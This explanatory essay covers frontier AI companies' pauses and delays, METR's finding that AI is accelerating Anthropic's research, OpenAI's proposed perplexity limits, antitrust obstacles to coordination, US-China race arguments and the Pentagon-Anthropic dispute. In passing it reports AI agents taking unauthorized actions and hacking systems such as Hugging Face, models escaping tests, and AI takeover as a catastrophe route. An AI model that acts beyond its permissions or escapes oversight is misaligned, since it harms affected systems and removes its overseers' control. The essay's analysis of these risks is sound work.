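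Setting an example with better practices works best for the company in the lead, because others feel more pressure to match it. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, so Mowshowitz doesn't think it justifies taking the lead.

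Competitors have copied Anthropic's practices in part, usually in a weaker form. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators on the same day, although it later gave them less access. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI vetted the customers for its own hacking model but began releasing it within about a week and offered it more widely. But Anthropic also weakened its own promise about pauses in February 2026, partly because of what its competitors might do.

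The theory would be more convincing if competitors had copied a practice that slowed them down. A government could help by making such a practice compulsory once one company had shown it was workable. California did this with safety frameworks, which companies were already writing voluntarily.

### What companies have held back

Restricting Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations cost Anthropic sales but didn't require it to stop training. Later restraint did affect development. After three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face hack (Fortune, 2026).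 On September 28 it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

These pauses followed accidents or specific concerns, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay Anthropic announced on November 30. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

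Anthropic is using the time to protect its models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable, and has moved technical staff to that work. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its staff's use of one model during testing. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing.

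Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances its capabilities to help develop a successor, which gives researchers time to examine the model first. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The race model predicts a gap like this, because a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that a common rule would also delay.

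Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion. A one-day rise in a new stock may have had other causes, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders would immediately abandon a company that slowed down.

| Act of restraint | What outsiders can see | What only insiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | That the public couldn't buy it | How much revenue Anthropic gave up |
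| Training pauses in the summer | The companies' own statements | Which training stopped, and for how long |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Perhaps a later release | Whether training would really have begun in November |
| 14-day wait before research use | The company's stated policy | When staff first used a model to build its successor |

A company could say it was delaying out of caution when it needed the delay anyway, for example because its chips were late. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the public can't rule it out. METR's embedded evaluators are better placed to check, because they could compare training records with the announcement and publish what they found. CAISI tests models, so it couldn't confirm that a company had stopped training one unless its agreements also gave it access to training records.

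### Anthropic's development speeds up

On November 5, less than four weeks before the delay, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

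On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. People still directed the work and used the models mostly as assistants.

The estimate includes models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Amodei first called for a slowdown during that period, on September 12.

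At 1.9 times the old rate, a year of work brings almost 11 months of extra progress, measured at the old rate. If Anthropic stopped all work during the six-week delay, it would lose about 11 weeks of that progress, or roughly a quarter of the gain. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is delaying only the pretraining of one model.

METR's figure has weaknesses. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A company also doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

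Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said the details were commercially sensitive.

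METR is at least willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and the questions were too coarse. After the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (quoted in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

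Some critics doubt that Anthropic ever wanted to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought in June that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). METR's finding is consistent with that view, but also with Anthropic wanting everyone to slow down and being unwilling to do so alone. The November delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa's view. A better test would be whether Anthropic extends the delay in January if its security work isn't finished.

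### The employees' letter and the September talks

Employees had asked for government help before the chief executives did. In July 2026, staff at several leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people eventually signed. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The letter carries some weight because the signatories see this pressure from inside the companies, but it didn't commit their employers to anything.

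OpenAI's leaders expressed similar worries while continuing to release models. The company launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose the restraint they can't manage alone.

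On September 15, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety rather than agreeing to slow or stop development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The companies were also reportedly working on an industry standards body. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman told employees the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

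Experience in other industries suggests that an AI standards body would need a government behind it. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear institute inspects plants and spreads good practice, and people generally consider it the more successful of the two. One likely reason is that, unlike Responsible Care, it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

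### OpenAI's proposed common limit

Companies can't agree to slow down unless they can measure how fast they are progressing. On November 22, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that considers ten options equally likely, and rules out all others, has a perplexity of 10, while perfect prediction would give 1. OpenAI uses the logarithm of this number, which also falls as prediction improves.

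Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on limits that they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the idea. Developers could, for example, go on to the next limit once they had a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

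OpenAI published its own figures to start the discussion. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model that scored about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is his best argument for setting a limit in advance, because developers can't test for dangers they haven't thought of.

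Perplexity has serious flaws as a speed limit, and OpenAI listed several of them. Developers train and test on different data, and a model can become more capable by reasoning at greater length without its perplexity changing (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)). Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. However, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

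Comparing companies may be easier than critics fear. Microsoft AI supported the proposal and measured its own MAI-2 Base model on the same evaluation data OpenAI used. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But if many developers had the test data, one could train on it and get a misleadingly good score. A government tester such as CAISI could keep the data secret and run the measurements itself.

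Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In the race model, publishing capabilities without agreeing on a limit could make everyone less safe. The figures are already public, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is known to have accepted a limit.

### What antitrust law allows

An agreement on limits would raise a legal problem, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company can decide by itself to slow down, but if several agree to do so, they are jointly limiting what customers can buy, as cartels do. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de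 l'IA veulent ralentir* that American antitrust specialists had similar concerns about a joint AI slowdown.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. The subscribers say slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the employees' letter as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier.

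The subscribers would have to show that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. Public statements of support for an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, though a court may give more weight to the private talks that Lehane disclosed. Harm looks even harder to prove, since METR found that Anthropic's development had sped up, and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A binding limit like the one Pachocki proposed would give future plaintiffs much clearer evidence of an agreement.

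The companies disagreed about how much legal protection they needed. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could coordinate on safety without one, and compared their work to cooperation between airlines. Both may be right, because sharing a method for detecting a dangerous model carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to train the next one. Askell and colleagues also recommended joint safety research, provided it complied with antitrust law and helped competition.

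Officials could authorise cooperation in several ways. Amodei suggested that the government mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, without necessarily taking part. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its assurance wouldn't stop customers from suing. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust enforcer, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption from antitrust law. He thought the companies were asking for barriers against new competitors, which he called "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

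Congress could give firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. In September, Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would let OpenAI warn Anthropic about a way models escape from tests, but it wouldn't cover an agreement to delay training. This limit partly addresses Ferguson's objection, because companies could exchange warnings without keeping anyone out of the market.

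The White House accord gives its six signatories a place to discuss common standards, and Altman has suggested that perplexity could be part of that discussion. But an accord can't suspend an act of Congress, so customers could still sue if the companies used those meetings to agree on a limit.

A law that slowed every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. If Congress required a 60-day wait before a new model could work on its successor, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't need to negotiate one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the subscribers who sued don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Companies that want a slower race can therefore jointly lobby for it with less legal risk than if they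 arranged it among themselves.

Governments may also have options short of a full licensing system. Barnett and Scher's 2025 list of open research questions includes which light interventions could coordinate a country's AI developers and reduce racing between them. One candidate is a common waiting period, which would apply to the leader first. Inspectors could check compliance against records of when staff used each model, but they would need to work inside the companies to see those records, and no American law yet gives them that right.

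## Do companies' warnings speed up or slow down the race between states?

A waiting period imposed by Congress would slow Anthropic and OpenAI equally, but not DeepSeek. American developers therefore tend to tell officials both that AI is dangerous and that the United States must not let China get ahead.

### Two messages and two effects

Officials who hear in a briefing that AI will decide which country is most powerful may treat it like a nuclear reactor and insist on inspections before anyone switches it on. The same briefing can also lead officials to treat AI like the atomic bomb in 1942 and try to build it first.

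*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the second reaction as a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking. In the paper's example, two states each score 3 if neither races to build AGI, and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, just as competing companies can each do better by being careless.

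Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture leaves out much of the danger of racing. To include that danger in the example, suppose that racing lowers a state's payoff by c because it makes a disaster more likely, and that the state expects its rival to hold back with probability p. The average payoff is then 3p for holding back and 4p + 2(1 − p) − c for racing, so holding back is better if p is greater than 2 − c. When c is 1.5, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

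These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the content of a warning matters. Persuading officials that AI could escape human control raises their estimate of c, while persuading them that China is determined to win lowers their estimate of p. A company that does both pushes the government in opposite directions.

### What three companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied in March, and all three used international competition to support their requests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI and Google as examples of companies repeating politicians' talk of a race.

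| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competition | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle | Very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, with the United States needing to stay ahead |
| Regulation | Relief from state laws for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | A federal law in place of state laws on frontier AI | Government tests of models for national security risks |
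| Chip exports | Easier sales to friendly countries, none to China | Looser rules, to spare American cloud companies | Tighter rules, including limits on Nvidia's H20 chip |
| Copyright | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Not among its main requests |

OpenAI stretched the China argument furthest by using it to defend training on copyrighted works, which has little to do with national security. Anthropic cited the same rivalry in asking for more government involvement, including better protection of AI companies against theft. So companies that invoke a race with China don't always ask for fewer rules. Each company's requests also suited its business. Google rents out computing power around the world, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips.

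The administration published the plan in July 2025 as "Winning the Race". It instructed CAISI to evaluate models for national security risks, as Anthropic had wanted. It also told agencies to consider a U.S. state's AI rules when awarding federal money, which was closer to what OpenAI and Google had wanted. That same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, contrary to Anthropic's advice. The administration had received more than 10,000 responses, so the overlap between the plan and a company's requests is weak evidence that the company changed the plan.

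### Were the claims about China right?

OpenAI's claim about 2030 was based on public information. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a country can pursue that goal without a crash programme to build AGI, and there was less evidence that China had one. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun.

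OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" in its submission. Chinese leaders' contact with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggests that the state has some influence over the company, but not day-to-day control. The subsidy claim is harder to support because Liang's own hedge fund financed DeepSeek.

The companies' accusations of distillation are better supported, because American security agencies repeated them in September 2026. But China denies the accusations, and the agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' own data.

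Officials can usually check a company's claims about China more easily than its claims about an unreleased model, because their intelligence agencies study China. When a company describes a secret Chinese programme in a private briefing, officials should ask those agencies about it before changing policy or spending money.

### Fewer rules on every side

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. When one government drops a rule, its rivals have a reason to drop theirs, and all of them end up less safe. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

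- The lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- Rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

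The reply about the lead is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index, which took them from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Two models can score about equally on it and still differ greatly in hacking ability.

Abiri's case is weakest on the cost of rules. Much of the research it cites is about environmental regulation, which one of the cited reviews found generally has small effects on competitiveness. A requirement to publish a safety framework may also have small effects, but a compulsory waiting period is meant to slow developers down.

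Governments have only partly followed the pattern Abiri describes. They have used race arguments to delay or prevent rules more often than to repeal them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because of concerns about competitiveness. But it kept its rules for frontier developers, the US Senate refused to block state AI laws, and China still makes companies register their chatbots.

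### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI would be against a state's own interest, even if that state would probably win. For the sake of argument, they grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate every other country), that national security depends on who gets it, and that another state is racing or soon will.

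They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- Whoever controls AGI uses it to dominate the world.
- A state attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Rapid changes weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the others. Companies' warnings bear most directly on the danger of a preventive attack. If a developer convinces the US government that AGI will bring total dominance, the Chinese government can hear the same argument and has more reason to act before the United States builds it.

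Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later question their earlier concessions, arguing that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, which would make winning less valuable. They also argue that when one state races, others become more likely to race, while cooperation and careful deterrence make them less likely to do so. They accept that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible.

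They also present the best arguments on the other side. If AGI would cure diseases, delaying it would leave people sick for longer. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study and to help with their work. And if AI speeds up AI research, even a short lead could become decisive. METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed makes that last argument stronger than it was in 2025. It also strengthens the case for caution, because people have less time to notice and correct a mistake.

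Much therefore depends on whether a state can know that its rival is holding back. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that lasting restraint needs international verification. Under the plan Barnett analyzes, states would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a set amount of computing. This is feasible at present because a few factories make almost all advanced chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of them.

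Verification may not stay feasible. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, so a fixed limit on computing would soon allow dangerous models. A state that has trained such a model also can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy, because even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Verification would have to start before training, and the United States and China have not agreed to anything like it.

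### The case for a democratic lead

The strongest case for staying ahead of China is that somebody will build very powerful AI, and countries with elections and independent courts are less likely to use it to oppress people. A comfortable lead also gives the leader time to be careful. This case doesn't require the United States to move as fast as possible. Export controls on chips increase its lead by slowing China, so in principle the United States could tighten them and slow its own developers too.

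Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it, thanks to their own innovation and to export controls. It concludes that democracies' main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

In January 2025, DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at a lower cost, which seemed to refute the case for export controls on chips. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made the controls more important. He argued that costs had been falling for years and that companies spend the savings on training better models, so a developer with more chips would still have the better models.

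By November 2026, Amodei wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still opposed a pause because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. In June he had called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder compared this proposal to Cold War thinking. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that such adversarial language leads to good outcomes.

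One worry is that export controls make cooperation impossible, and events in November gave some early evidence on this. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen.

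China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the meeting between Xi and Trump went ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, by China's account, the two leaders promised to cooperate more on AI. So export controls and talks can coexist for at least a few days. But a promise to cooperate is easy to make, and China could still retaliate by restricting the minerals that American chipmakers need.

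A more serious problem is that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. According to *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report from An ninh Thủ đô, Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States would not slow down, because that would weaken its advantage over China. If that remains the policy, export controls may still keep powerful AI away from an authoritarian government, but they won't give American developers time to be careful.

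### When the overseer is also a customer

Governments that think AI is strategically decisive also want to use it. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements of the same size.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

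The Pentagon said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The Pentagon and Anthropic therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide how the military could use the model. The best argument for the Pentagon, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, is that it can't plan an operation around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But Anthropic had less control than that suggests, because the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used the model.

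On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

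The Pentagon could punish Anthropic more easily because another supplier was ready to replace it. Hegseth had told the company that other vendors had never raised concerns like its own. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law for these protections. OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism.

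Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and got opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court or party | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
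| October 13 | Anthropic | Asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| November 18 | Trump administration | Urged the full court to refuse |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The law in the San Francisco case requires a bad motive, and Judge Lin found none. The appeals court read the other law as not requiring one, so it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that defence contractors may meanwhile have to report their use of Anthropic's products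 or stop using them in Pentagon work.

Emil Michael's roles show the conflict of interest. He negotiated with Amodei over the contract and then wrote the memorandum that justified the blacklisting. In September he took part in Anthropic's call about AI safety risks, and in October he became one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. A company that tells Michael its model is unreliable is informing both a safety official and a dissatisfied customer who can use the admission against it.

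Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the Pentagon's AI strategy. Seventeen former officials argue in a court filing that developers will be less willing to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for safeguards it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

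The government also needs Anthropic, which limits how severely it punishes the company. Judge Lin observed that officials were discussing sensitive uses of Mythos while defending the blacklisting in court. On November 20, Michael still called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids weapons development and battlefield management, a broader set of limits than the two restrictions in the court's account.

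### What states have agreed so far

The most concrete agreement between the United States and China is an alert system. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

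The hacks by OpenAI's agents that summer showed why such a channel might help. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if an American AI agent accidentally got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain what happened.

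The two governments have not publicly defined an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Center for American Progress had wanted discussions on how to slow frontier development to begin at the September talks. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

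Companies' warnings may have helped create the channel. Amodei called for coordination with China on September 12, and about a week later Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. But the hacks had already given both governments a reason to talk, so the timing is weak evidence of Amodei's influence.

At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi went a little further. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves open whether it could in smaller ones. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions only keeping AI under human control. The reported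 understanding is close to one of the two limits over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, though Trump had rejected that limit when Anthropic tried to set it as a supplier.

Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help each government judge whether the other takes the dangers seriously. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen meetings.

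Other initiatives include more countries but place fewer demands on the two rivals. On November 9, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt his principles on human control as a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

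| Initiative | What companies did | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Amodei urged coordination beforehand and praised the channel afterwards | A political promise to set up the channel and exchange views |
| US-China understanding on military AI | No known part | Nothing in a published joint text |
| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, Google and Meta did not | Voluntary promises, without the United States or China |
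| Manchester Compact | Amodei and Hassabis spoke to Burnham before he presented it | Nothing yet |
| UN appeal | No known part, though the Security Council had invited American and Chinese developers in September | Nothing |

The incident channel will also depend on what companies tell their own governments. The US government can't warn China about a runaway agent it doesn't know about, and California's reporting law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. If Congress required developers to report any unauthorized entry into a foreign system within hours, American officials would have information to pass on. China would need a similar rule for its own developers, and each government would have to trust the other to report even incidents it could still hide.
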